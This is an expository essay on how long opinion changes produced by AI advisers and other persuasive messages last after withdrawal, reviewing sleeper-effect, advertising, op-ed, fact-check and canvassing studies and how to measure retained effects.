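# How long conclusions reached with an AI adviser last once the adviser is withdrawn

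## What it means for a conclusion to last without the adviser

A man rates his support for a carbon tax at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. He discusses the tax with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then rates his support at 60. Two months later, a survey company asks him the same question, and he answers 50 without access to the chatbot. Half of the change appears to have lasted.

The chatbot in this story is an AI adviser, meaning an AI system that gives a person information, arguments or recommendations while the person forms a view. Withdrawal is the later stage, when the person answers or reasons again without it. Persuasion researchers have long retested people weeks or months after a message to see how much of its effect remained, and a few have now done the same after conversations with large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. These follow-ups can show fairly directly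 whether a new conclusion lasts after withdrawal. It is much harder to tell from a rating on a scale whether the man understood the reasons for his new view or only took the chatbot's word for it.

The question matters more because some writers hope AI advisers will help people settle far larger matters than a tax. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, imagines a "Long Reflection" in which humanity, once safe from extinction, takes its time to decide what future it wants. Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, discussed in *AI as IA* (2025), is a moral AI adviser that would start from a user's own stated values and work out what follows from them. William MacAskill, in *How to make the future better* (2025), thinks advanced AI could help people "morally reflect", and guesses that society is likelier to rely on AI advice too little than too much. He also warns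 that very powerful persuasion may become possible and that people may not know which AIs to trust. In Forethought's *Better Futures* he hopes for advisers that gently guide users towards "more enlightened aims", but users may find it hard to tell this from being steered towards somebody else's aims. Comparing their conclusions with those of other advised people would not tell them which had happened, since Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* concedes that people who start from different intuitions could end up far apart even with superintelligent help. If someone can put the adviser away, work through the question alone and reach the same conclusion, that is some reason to think they were not merely steered there.

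### Answering again and thinking again

A person can "end up in the same place" through re-rating or reconsideration, and may do so in one way but not the other. In re-rating, a person answers the same survey question again without being asked to think it through again. The man in the carbon tax example reads the question, has a rough sense of where he stands, and ticks 50 within a few seconds. In reconsideration, he works through the question and its reasons before he answers. He considers why the tax should cut emissions, what it would do to a poor household with a long drive to work, and whether a rebate would fix that.

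He might re-rate at 60, then drop to 40 when he tries to rebuild the case and can't. Or he might have drifted to 50 out of vagueness and climb back to 60 once he goes over the arguments. The steering check just described requires him to reconsider the arguments, but most follow-ups collect only a new rating, and follow-ups of any sort are scarce in this field. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since updated to cover work up to October 2025, found that nearly all experiments measured opinion straight after exposure.

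If the man has kept something, it could be acceptance or understanding. Acceptance means holding a conclusion because the adviser said it, without being able to see why it holds. Understanding means grasping why it holds, and a person shows it by explaining the conclusion, answering objections and applying its reasons to new cases. The terms follow a distinction in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) between deferring to an adviser and weighing the adviser's reasons for oneself. Someone who believes that matter has more than four phases because a physicist said so has deferred. Someone whose friend points out that a downhill mountain bike is a poor buy for a flat, paved commute can see the point without trusting the friend's taste in bikes. Landes and colleagues note that people often defer and weigh reasons at the same time. Acceptance is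 not always a fault, since most of us hold most of our beliefs about physics this way. They argue that it is more troubling in morals, where the way a person reaches an answer matters as well as the answer.

### How much of the change is left

One man's three answers cannot show what the chatbot did, because nobody knows what he would have answered without it. Researchers get round this with groups. They assign some people at random to talk with the adviser and others to a control group, which gets no message or an irrelevant one, and they compare averages. Take an invented experiment with these results:

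| Average support | Before | Just after | Two months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treated group | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Control group | 40 | 42 | 44 |

Write T for the treated group's average and C for the control group's, with 0, 1 and 2 for the three occasions. The immediate effect is the treated group's change minus the control group's change, measured just after the conversation. The delayed effect is the same difference at the follow-up, and the retained share is the second divided by the first, in the same people:

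$$\text{immediate effect} = (T_1 - T_0) - (C_1 - C_0) = 20 - 2 = 18$$

$$\text{delayed effect} = (T_2 - T_0) - (C_2 - C_0) = 10 - 4 = 6$$

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\text{delayed effect}}{\text{immediate effect}} = \frac{6}{18} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The treated group rose by 20 points, of which 10 remained. But the control group rose by 4 points with no adviser, so 4 of those 10 points would probably have come anyway. Someone who looked only at the treated group would miss this and report that half the change had lasted.

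The retained share does not show how many people kept their conclusions. A third could mean that everybody kept a third of their change, or that a third of the people kept all of it and the rest went back to where they began. The difference matters if we want to know whether people made a conclusion their own, but the averages cannot distinguish the two cases. Decay, a fall in the effect between the immediate measurement and the follow-up, can also occur when nobody changes back, because the effect is the difference between two groups. Suppose the treated group's average had stayed at 60 for the whole two months while a run of news stories lifted the control group's to 54. The delayed effect would again be 20 − 14 = 6, and the retained share again a third.

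An effect of 18 can change in four ways by the follow-up. It may stay at about 18 (stability), drop to 6 (partial decay), fall to zero (full return), or grow. In a full return, the treated group is level with the control group again, though not necessarily back at 40. Growth is unusual. Kumkale and Albarracín write in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004) that a message ordinarily has most influence soon after people receive it. They study the exception, the sleeper effect, in which a message's influence rises over time after something that first held it back, such as a distrusted source, has lost its force. They also insist on measuring the change against a control group. If a message first repels people, so that they fall below the control group, a later climb back to the control group's level is only the repulsion wearing off.

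A single follow-up cannot show how an effect changed before it was measured. An effect of 6 at two months may have dropped steeply in the first week and then held steady, or it may have declined slowly and still be declining.

### What can distort a follow-up

Some people never answer the second survey, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose the people who came back in the invented experiment had shown an immediate effect of only 9. Their delayed effect of 6 would be two thirds of that, but dividing it by the full sample's 18 would wrongly give one third. The retained share must therefore be calculated from the same people on both occasions. This still leaves the absent people's opinions unknown, and if more people drop out of one group than the other, the two groups may no longer be comparable. A study can lose a good part of its sample even over a short gap. Cárdaba, Briñol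 and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of Need for Cognition on the stability of prejudiced attitudes*, gave students in Madrid a message in favour of South American immigrants, or one about swipe cards, and asked for their attitudes to immigrants at once and again two days later. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the published regressions, the first analysis included about 72 students and the second about 59.

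The same experiment shows how memory can affect the results. The students returned to the same laboratory and answered on the same four nine-point scales. Anyone who remembered ticking a 7 on Monday could tick it again on Wednesday, either to be consistent or to finish quickly. This is less likely after two months, which is one advantage of long delays.

People may also give the answer they think the researchers want. Noels and colleagues warn that participants may guess a study's purpose when each person goes through several conditions. Being surveyed a second time by the same researchers gives participants another chance to guess. A control group does not remove this bias, because only people in the treatment group know which way the chatbot was arguing.

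A control group accounts for events that shift everyone's views alike, such as a jump in fuel prices between the two surveys. It works less well when the conversation with the adviser has changed how people interpret the news. Someone who has just learned how a carbon rebate works may read a story about fuel prices differently from someone who hasn't, and that difference could arguably count as either a distortion or part of the adviser's effect.

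A newer problem is that participants may use AI again before the follow-up. If the man asked a chatbot about the carbon tax again in week five and nobody recorded it, the adviser was never really withdrawn, and his 50 is not an unaided answer. The second conversation might have reminded him of the first one's arguments, so the follow-up would overstate what he can retain on his own. A different chatbot might instead have persuaded him to reject them. People in the control group can ask chatbots too, which tends to shrink the measured gap between the groups if those chatbots lean the same way as the adviser. Researchers can ask participants what they have used since, but then they rely on people remembering and admitting it.

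### Why careful thought should make a conclusion last

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), the opening chapter of their book on attitude change, predicts that whether a change of mind lasts depends on elaboration. Elaboration is careful thinking about the arguments in a message, as opposed to reliance on cues such as who is speaking or how many arguments there are. People elaborate more when they have a motive, for instance because the issue affects them, and when they are able to. A person who badly wants to get a question right but cannot follow the argument may have to fall back on cues.

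Petty and Cacioppo predict that attitude changes based mostly on arguments will last longer, guide behaviour better and resist opposing arguments better than changes based mostly on cues. The proposed mechanism is a kind of rehearsal. To judge each new argument, people must recall what they already believe about the subject and compare it with the argument. Each repetition strengthens the links between those beliefs and makes both the attitude and its supports easier to recall. Someone who agrees because an expert said so may do this only once. People who notice that they have thought hard may also hold their conclusion with more confidence, and so give it up more slowly.

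According to Petty and Cacioppo, people who search through what they know before answering will find the supporting arguments more readily if they elaborated on them when they first considered them. But people who don't search will still tend to repeat the attitude, because the attitude itself has become easier to retrieve. So people can give the same rating again just because they remember their earlier verdict, without reconsidering the arguments for it.

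The prediction that attitudes formed through careful thought last longer comes with qualifications that matter for AI advisers. It compares people who received the same message and changed their attitudes by the same amount. Enough repetition of a message and its cues may produce an equally durable attitude, so durability alone does not prove careful thought. Careful thought can also be biased, in that a person may reason at length toward the conclusion they already wanted and end up with a firm, well-rehearsed mistake.

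An early experiment by Chaiken (1980), the first of two reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, fits the prediction, although Chaiken was working from a parallel theory. In it, 207 students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to trimesters. He praised undergraduates in some versions and insulted them in others, and he gave either two arguments or six. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it, while the others expected to discuss a different topic. About ten days later an interviewer telephoned the students.

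Chaiken measured change as the difference from students who had read about the other topic, so the figures below already account for a control group. They are in points on a 15-point scale.

| Students expected to discuss | Administrator | Just after | About ten days later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| His topic | likable | 2.48 | 2.78 |
| His topic | unlikable | 1.88 | 1.54 |
| Another topic | likable | 2.59 | 1.65 |
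| Another topic | unlikable | 1.18 | 1.00 |

The two rows with the likable administrator make the best comparison, because those students began with almost the same amount of change. The change held among students who had a reason to think, but fell to about 64% of its initial size among those who had none, the only statistically significant drop in the four rows. The apparent stability in the bottom row means little, because the retained share is a fraction of an initial change that was barely distinguishable from zero.

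Chaiken designed the follow-up carefully. The caller did not know which version a student had read, presented the call as a campus opinion survey, and checked for suspicion afterwards. The analysis left out 13 students who never got the second set of questions and two who connected the call with the laboratory. The evidence is still modest. The pattern only just reached statistical significance, and the students expecting to discuss the topic recalled only slightly more arguments than the others, 2.40 against 1.98 on average. Cárdaba and colleagues found something similar in Madrid. The message about immigrants at first moved students equally whether or not they enjoyed hard thinking, but two days later its effect was detectable only among those who did. However, that trait can't be randomly assigned, and people who enjoy thinking may differ from others in ways that also make opinions last.

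Participants in both experiments were asked to repeat their ratings. Chaiken's caller never asked students to make the case for trimesters again, so the call could not distinguish a student who had kept the opinion but forgotten all six arguments from one who could still defend it.

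## The sleeper effect and memory for who said it

A message can become more persuasive over time if people forget why they doubted it. The first evidence came from the Second World War, when Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield asked US soldiers for their opinions either five days or nine weeks after a showing of an army propaganda film. According to Kumkale and Albarracín, the difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger at nine weeks. Hovland and his colleagues published the result in 1949 and named it the sleeper effect. They suggested that the soldiers at first resisted the film's message because they suspected the army's motives, but weeks later remembered the content and not who had made it. This was a guess, because they had studied only one source and couldn't compare a suspected source with a trusted one.

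### Oppenheimer and *Pravda*

Hovland and Weiss made that comparison in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). They gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles, on antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. The same article carried a trusted name in some booklets and a distrusted one in others. For example, the submarine article named as its source either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what looked like an unrelated national survey, then again straight after reading and once more four weeks later. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, which left 244 readings to analyse.

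Hovland and Weiss counted how often students moved towards an article's position and subtracted how often they moved away from it. Straight after reading, the net figure was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later it had fallen to 12.3% for trusted sources and risen to 14.0% for distrusted ones, so trusted sources no longer had an advantage. Students learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones. On a factual quiz, they got 84.0% right after reading a trusted source and 81.5% after a distrusted one, and a month later they got 64.5% and 66.7%.

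Later researchers distinguished two kinds of sleeper effect, because a gap like this can close in different ways. In an absolute sleeper effect, the distrusted message gains influence over time, by more than any drift in a control group that received no message. A relative sleeper effect requires only that the distrusted message lose less influence than the trusted one. Suppose a trusted version of the carbon tax message starts with an effect of 18 points and falls to 8. If the distrusted version stays at 6 throughout, the effect is relative, because that version has not become more persuasive. If the distrusted version instead climbs from 2 to 8, the effect is absolute.

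Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, wanted to use the absolute effect to study something else but couldn't produce it in seven experiments with 656 people in all. Participants watched a videotaped message against the wide use of penicillin, against annual medical check-ups or in favour of huge doses of vitamin C. In some experiments the distrusted speaker was a "nature therapist" hostile to modern medicine. In others the experimenters warned people that the content was not necessarily factual. Agreement among people who had reason for distrust was flat 10 to 14 days later, although the combined sample was large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting a half-point rise on the 15-point scale. Messages from the trusted speaker did become less persuasive over time, at least among people who had not received counterarguments beforehand, so the experiments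 showed only the relative effect.

Gillig and Greenwald then reviewed the earlier work. Only some of the opinion questions in the 1949 study had shown the effect, and the study included no rule for predicting which ones would. No laboratory experiment since then had found a statistically significant rise in agreement with a distrusted source. Hovland and Weiss had shown only that agreement with trusted and distrusted sources changed differently over time, and most of that difference could have come from trusted sources losing influence. Gillig and Greenwald concluded that they did not know where, if anywhere, the sleeper effect occurred.

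### What people might be forgetting

Hovland and his colleagues first proposed that the sleeper effect was simply due to forgetting. Suppose the man asked about the carbon tax reads a good case for it, then notices that the author works for a firm that would profit from the tax. He discounts the case and his rating hardly moves. Over the next month he forgets the firm but remembers some of the arguments. When the survey company calls, he no longer remembers why he discounted them, and his rating goes up.

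The Yale data fit this poorly. Among students who had disagreed with a distrusted source, 93% could name it straight after reading and 55% still could four weeks later, though this was the steepest loss of any group. Recall of trusted sources' names fell almost as fast, to between 61% and 64%.

Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed dissociation. The man still knows about the firm and would name it if asked who wrote the article, but the survey question mentions only the tax, and he now recalls the arguments without thinking of the firm. Kelman and Hovland tested the idea in 1953 by reminding some people of the speaker just before the delayed questions. Gillig and Greenwald report that the reminder restored the difference between trusted and distrusted speakers. They add that this shows the link between speaker and arguments had weakened, but a weakened link does not guarantee a rise in persuasion.

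Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, preferred an explanation by different rates of decay. They treated the message and the warning about its source as two separate messages that push in opposite directions. Each loses force with time, and the sleeper effect appears when the warning loses it faster. With invented numbers on the carbon tax scale, where the arguments alone would add 20 points and the warning takes off 20:

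$$\text{just after: } 20 - 20 = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{six weeks later: } 10 - 2 = 8$$

This can happen even if the man remembers both the article and the warning, because the warning no longer moves him much. In the example, the arguments have lost half their force, so a message can become more persuasive overall even as its arguments weaken. The arithmetic also limits the delayed effect to what the arguments would have kept on their own.

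The explanations differ over whether the timing of the warning matters. If the link between source and message simply weakens with time, a warning before the message should wear off just as one after it does. Pratkanis and colleagues expected the order to matter a great deal. Someone warned in advance is more inclined to argue with the message while reading it, so the arguments have less effect from the start, and the message and the warning are more likely to be remembered together. A warning that comes afterwards has to counter arguments the reader has already absorbed.

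### Warnings before and warnings after

Pratkanis and colleagues tested warnings given before and after a message in 17 experiments. In the first 16, 478 people read short messages about consumer brands or public policy on computer terminals, with a delay of a few screens between each message and the question about it. Of the 26 tests of the absolute sleeper effect in these experiments, five were statistically significant, and in four of those the warning came after the message. Averaged over all the tests, agreement with the message rose very slightly over the delay when the warning came later and stayed flat when it came earlier or at the same time.

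The last experiment used a real delay and repeated a procedure that Gruder and colleagues had used to obtain the effect in 1978. Students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week, going through each paragraph twice and underlining its main point. After reading a note from the editor saying that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false, they rated the author's trustworthiness and gave their own opinions. Six weeks later an interviewer telephoned them for what sounded like an unrelated university survey, and reached 294 of the 400.

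Students who read the note last at first agreed with the article about as much as a group that had read nothing on the subject. Six weeks later, they had moved significantly towards the article's position. Agreement did not rise among students who had read the same note first, and it fell among those who had never seen the note. Only 8.4% could correctly recall what the note said. This is the clearest demonstration of the sleeper effect in the series, but it rests on a single topic, and Gruder and colleagues had failed to get the effect with a message about right turns at red lights.

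Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports, including 12 of these experiments. The individual experiments were mostly too small to be conclusive on their own, as the typical group with a reason for distrust had 27 people. The figures below are the average changes in agreement with the message between the immediate and delayed measurements, in standard deviations. A positive number means agreement rose.

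| What people received | Average change | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message from a trusted source | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| Message with no added information about its source | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| Message with a reason for distrust | +0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| No message | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 |

People who had a reason to distrust a message became slightly more persuaded over time, but people who had read no message shifted by the same amount. Kumkale and Albarracín therefore concluded that the overall sleeper effect is only relative. Another comparison in their review seems to favor an absolute effect. People with a reason for distrust were on average 0.19 above the no-message groups at first and 0.30 above them later. But those two averages come from 26 and 22 data sets, and their margins of error overlap.

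Results also varied considerably around the overall average. When the warning came after the message, and people had the ability and motivation to think about the arguments, agreement rose over time by about 0.25, significantly more than the drift without a message. It did not rise when the warning came first, even under the same favourable conditions for thought. In one of the underlying experiments, by Mazursky and Schul, people read about a new car and then a disclaimer. Those asked to picture themselves driving the car and to write down their thoughts on each argument became more favourable with time (0.59), while those without such instructions became less favourable (−0.26, though the interval runs well above zero). Elaboration, which helps ordinary changes of mind to last, seems to matter here because it makes the arguments strong enough to keep influencing people after the warning's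 effect has faded.

The rise also depended on the kind of warning, averaging 0.22 for disclaimers, such as the editor's note, and 0.02 for distrusted sources. Timing explains part of this difference, because every disclaimer came after its message. When researchers named a distrusted source after the message, the average rise was 0.09, with an interval that includes zero. When they named it beforehand, the change was −0.02. The rise was also larger when the warning had cancelled most of the immediate persuasion and when fewer people later remembered the warning, although the evidence on memory comes from only 11 data sets.

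### When the speaker outlasts the argument

All these accounts assume that people remember arguments longer than they remember who made them. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) doubted this in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*. They remark that most middle-aged Americans probably remember that Michael Dukakis governed Massachusetts, but very few could give his arguments on prison reform. If people can forget a bad source but remember its good arguments, the reverse might also happen, with people remembering a good source after forgetting its bad arguments.

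Their first experiment involved 215 students and an invented party in a student election. Each student saw one advertisement about the party's proposals and another about its candidates, one of which was always strong and the other weak. Strong proposals, such as higher pay for students on work-study programmes, were paired with candidates who were part-time students and had not chosen a major. Weak proposals, such as a webcam showing the queue at the registrar's office, were paired with candidates who were experienced students of politics and law. After the students first rated the party, half answered questions about the proposals and half about the candidates, and they tried to recall what they had just been asked about. They rated the party again after about 45 minutes of other tasks.

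In a second experiment, with 74 students, the researchers directed attention earlier by asking students to read one of the advertisements twice and underline its key words before giving any rating. The changes below are in points on a scale from −5 to +5.

| Proposals and candidates | Students attended to | Change, first experiment | Change, second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak proposals, credible candidates | Candidates | +0.40 | +0.50 |
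| Weak proposals, credible candidates | Proposals | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Strong proposals, doubtful candidates | Proposals | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Strong proposals, doubtful candidates | Candidates | −0.53 | +0.04 |

Support grew in all four cases where students had attended to the favourable half of the material, and each increase was statistically significant. The immediate ratings had been close to neutral whatever the students attended to. Students also remembered more of what they had attended to. In the second experiment, those who had concentrated on the proposals later recalled an average of 2.7 of the four, compared with 1.8 for the others. It is less certain that memory caused the change in support, because students listed what they remembered only after giving their second rating, and a statistical analysis in which the change in attitude shaped recall also fitted the data.

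The third experiment took place in Turkey, with 144 students and a delay of a week. Two groups read three weak arguments for Turkey joining the European Union, attributed to a well-qualified professor. One of these groups rated the professor's expertise and trustworthiness before giving an opinion. The other went straight to the opinion questions, and a control group read nothing. Over the week, support rose by 0.44 points among students who had rated the professor, and barely changed among the other readers (+0.02) or the control group (−0.09). Students who had rated the professor averaged 0.75 points above the control group at first and 1.28 points above it a week later.

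This is a new kind of absolute sleeper effect, but the evidence for it is thin. The increases are around half a point on an 11-point scale. Two of the experiments lasted under an hour and had no control group that received no message. In the Turkish experiment, students had not fully discounted the weak arguments at first, and the researchers assigned whole sessions, not individual students, to each condition. It also had no group that concentrated on the weak arguments, so it repeats only part of the earlier pattern.

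### Predictions for AI advisers

The sources in these experiments were people, publications and organisations. None was an AI system, so any conclusions about AI advisers are predictions.

The best supported prediction concerns two advisers that give the same arguments, one trusted and the other not. The trusted adviser should persuade people more at first, but most of its advantage should disappear within weeks, chiefly because its own effect fades. If so, a study that measured opinion only at the end of the conversation would exaggerate how much trust in an AI matters.

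For a distrusted adviser that argues well, an absolute rise is much less certain. People usually know they are talking to a chatbot before it gives its first argument, which matches the condition where the average change was −0.02. A rise is likelier if someone thinks the arguments through and only afterwards learns that an AI wrote them, or that a company with a stake in the carbon tax paid for the chatbot. Even then, the human studies suggest a small rise, perhaps nearer 0.1 than 0.25 standard deviations unless the disclosure is as blunt as the editor's note. The distrust must also have blocked most of the persuasion at first. If the man moves 18 points despite his doubts, the change will probably decay as usual. If this prediction holds, a label or correction shown at the end of a conversation would protect people less a month later than it did that day.

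Remembering the source could also prevent the delayed rise in agreement. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect where a position and its source are so closely linked that people recall them together. A fifteen-minute conversation with a chatbot may link them more closely than a name at the end of an article does. A follow-up survey that begins by mentioning the chatbot could also bring back people's distrust just before they answer, as Kelman and Hovland's reminder did.

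Now suppose the man trusts the adviser, perhaps because a university he respects built it, but its arguments are poor. If he attends to the arguments, he should discount them, and his view should stay where it is or slip back. If he attends to the adviser's credentials, his support should rise over the following days as he forgets the poor arguments but keeps his good impression of the adviser. That rise should show up in re-rating, but it should be less likely to survive reconsideration, when he looks for the reasons and finds weak ones or none. The 2017 experiments did not ask anyone to reconsider in this way.

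Researchers could produce either pattern by accident. In Turkey, the only difference between the readers whose support grew and those whose support didn't was two questions about the professor. In the experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues, rating trustworthiness just before the opinion question seemed to deepen the initial discounting, from which the later rise began. Asking people "How much do you trust this AI?" before asking about the carbon tax might therefore change the trend the survey is meant to measure.

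A rise in the adviser's influence after withdrawal would therefore not show whether people had remembered good arguments and forgotten their distrust of the adviser, or remembered their trust and forgotten that the arguments were bad. One study of moral judgments, described later, reports that a chatbot's influence grew over two weeks. To explain such a rise, researchers would need to vary the quality of the arguments and the credibility of the adviser separately, and ask people at the follow-up what they remember of each.

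## How long the effects of advertisements, articles and canvassers last

Most changes of opinion fade after the message that caused them, but some vanish within a week and others are still measurable months later. If half of an AI adviser's effect remained after a month, that would be impressive compared with a television advertisement but unremarkable compared with a newspaper article.

### Television advertisements

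In January 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for re-election as governor of Texas let researchers randomly choose when its television advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how often they would run. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of the experiment, which used about $2 million of television and radio advertising. The main television advertisement contained little argument. It showed landscapes and ordinary Texans while Perry spoke of pride in the state. Every day, interviewers telephoned randomly chosen voters and asked which candidate they preferred, without mentioning the advertisements.

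Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements aired, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. The effect in the following week was −0.17 points, so none of the gain remained. Because the interviewers called new voters each day, these figures compare different groups of voters over time and do not strictly measure how much of the effect lasted in the same people.

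Weekly figures can't show how quickly the effect faded within the week. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) matched records of where advertisements had run with surveys of voters. It estimated that half the effect disappeared in about four days in the 2000 presidential race, and in one or two days in the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House. At the 2006 rates, between 1% and 9% of an effect would remain after a week. For Perry that would be less than half a point, which fits the Texas result.

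Hill and colleagues found that a small part of the presidential advertisements' effect lasted at least six weeks. If the effect had halved every four days throughout, less than a thousandth of it would have remained by then. About half of the effect remaining on Election Day came from the final week's advertisements, and the other half came from those of the previous five weeks. These estimates are less certain than the Texas ones because the campaigns, not the researchers, chose where to advertise.

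### Opinion articles and fact-checks

Opinion articles also lose much of their effect early, but they keep far more of it. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) recruited about 3,570 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one of five published articles or, in the control group, nothing. The articles argued for libertarian policies, such as a flat tax or vouchers for veterans to buy private health insurance. Reading one took two to four minutes on average.

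Immediately after reading, readers were between 0.43 and 0.92 points closer to the article's position than the control group, on a 7-point scale. About half of this effect remained after both ten and 30 days, although Coppock and colleagues had expected it to keep declining. They suggested that an article brings certain considerations to the front of the reader's mind, which wears off quickly (they call this priming), and also gives the reader new information, which stays. They did not test this explanation, because they used whole, real articles and could not separate the two effects.

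The researchers calculated the later effects from people who answered all three surveys. They also gave about half the participants a distraction at the second survey, in case people were repeating remembered answers or guessing what the researchers wanted. The Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that employed two of the three researchers, paid the participants. But the researchers had registered most of their analyses in advance, and Cato had agreed that they could publish whatever they found.

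An earlier manuscript by Coppock, *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, pooled 18 survey experiments with follow-ups and again found that about half the effect remained after ten days. The effects of messages that supplied information lasted longer than those of messages that only framed an issue by making one side of it more prominent. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Jeong, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip from partisan media could last up to a week.

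Fact-checks also supply information, but the evidence that their effects last is weaker than first reported. Coppock and a different team (2023) ran eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election. They reported that 66% of a fact-check's effect on factual beliefs remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. The *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* corrects those figures to 48.9% and 34.3%. The second figure has a 95% interval from −7% to 76%, so the effect may have disappeared entirely by then. The original claim of an effect beyond two weeks rested on a copying mistake in the analysis code, which used answers from the wrong survey.

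The corrected figure of 34.3% is an average that describes individual fact-checks poorly, because it comes mainly from one whose effect lasted. The team followed six claims for more than two weeks. Five of the corrections had a detectable effect at first, but only one still did at the end. That correction, which concerned something Donald Trump had supposedly said about separating migrant children from their parents, had lost almost none of its effect.

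Fact-checks also changed people's beliefs much more than their attitudes. According to the errata, the effect on attitudes towards the people and institutions involved was 0.80 points, roughly a thirteenth of the effect on beliefs. Someone can accept that a politician never said a particular sentence and keep nearly the same opinion of the politician. Even if an AI adviser's correction of a fact about the carbon tax lasts, support for the tax may hardly change.

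### Conversations on the doorstep

Some of the longest-lasting effects come from canvassers who talk with voters at home. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, studied conversations of about ten minutes in Miami. Canvassers asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, then encouraged them to compare it with what transgender people go through. A control group talked about recycling. Of the voters assigned to either conversation, 501 came to the door, and the researchers invited them to online surveys after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months. The surveys looked unrelated to the visit, with dozens of questions on other subjects. In every survey, voters who had discussed transgender people were more accepting of them than the control group was.

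In their answers about a law against discrimination, the two groups did not differ at three days or three weeks. The treated group was more supportive by 0.36 points at six weeks and 0.30 points at three months, on a scale from −3 to +3. This delayed difference may not be a sleeper effect, because the researchers had changed the question. From the sixth week, the question explained what "transgender" meant, which the canvassers had already told the treated group. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the control group had not known the word.

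In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) then tested which part of such a conversation matters. In Tennessee and California, canvassers talked with voters about unauthorised immigrants. In the full version, they listened without judging, told stories about immigrants they knew, and asked voters to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion. They also corrected common misconceptions and gave arguments for more welcoming policies. A shorter version kept the corrections and arguments but left out the stories. A third group of voters chatted briefly with canvassers about something else.

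The full version raised support for welcoming policies by 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. The version with arguments alone had no detectable effect at any point. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that the exchange of stories caused the difference. The experiment also shows that a change of opinion can last for months when the arguments alone would not have produced it.

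It is less clear which stories matter. In a second experiment, on transgender people, some canvassers showed voters a video of a transgender woman describing an incident in a restaurant, without telling their own stories or asking for the voter's. The effects of these conversations also lasted at least a month. Voters therefore did not need to recall a parallel experience, which Broockman and Kalla had emphasised in Miami. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) later separated three uses of stories and supported "perspective-getting", in which the listener hears about the other group's experiences.

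The canvassers' effects are durable but small. In the immigration experiment, voters strongly supported 33% of the welcoming policies on average, up from 29%. The opinion articles initially moved people by 0.28 to 0.70 standard deviations on a broader measure, so half of that would still exceed the canvassers' effect at any follow-up. The comparison is rough, since the canvassers' figures include people who opened the door and then declined to talk. Persuading people with the articles was also easier, because participants were paid to read them.

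### When a second message argues the other way

People who change their minds usually hear the other side later. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people opposing messages at different times. People typically ended up closer to the more recent message, because the effect of the earlier one had already mostly faded. Those who processed the first message more deliberately were more likely to keep the opinion they had formed from it.

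The difference is when a person forms a judgment. Suppose the man with the carbon tax hears that a rebate would leave most poor households better off. If he asks himself at once whether this makes him favour the tax, he adjusts his opinion and remembers the result, which psychologists call online processing. If he just listens, he has to form an opinion from whatever he remembers when the survey company calls. In this memory-based processing, an opposing argument he heard yesterday will probably influence him more than an argument he heard three weeks ago.

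In one experiment, Chong and Druckman asked some people to judge how each statement about the USA PATRIOT Act, a surveillance law, affected their support for it, and others to judge only the statement's wording. The first group's opinions proved more stable. Because the researchers assigned these tasks, the finding is stronger than comparisons between people who do and don't enjoy thinking, like the one in Madrid. Hill and colleagues describe a comparison of that weaker kind, also by Chong and Druckman, in which arguments about urban growth had mostly lost their effect after 21 days, except among the few people who most enjoyed hard thinking. In Chong and Druckman's *Counter-Framing Effects*, people motivated to form strong opinions from the first message tended to defend them against later ones, at least under some conditions.

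Online processing can preserve an opinion after the person has forgotten the reasons for it. Hill and colleagues describe an experiment by Milton Lodge and others in which people read the positions of invented candidates and evaluated the candidates after a delay. The evaluations reflected all the positions people had read, including those they could no longer recall. But when another researcher, Mitchell, spread the positions over several weeks, each week's evaluation depended mostly on that week's new position. People had kept a running tally of their reactions but did not rely on it much.

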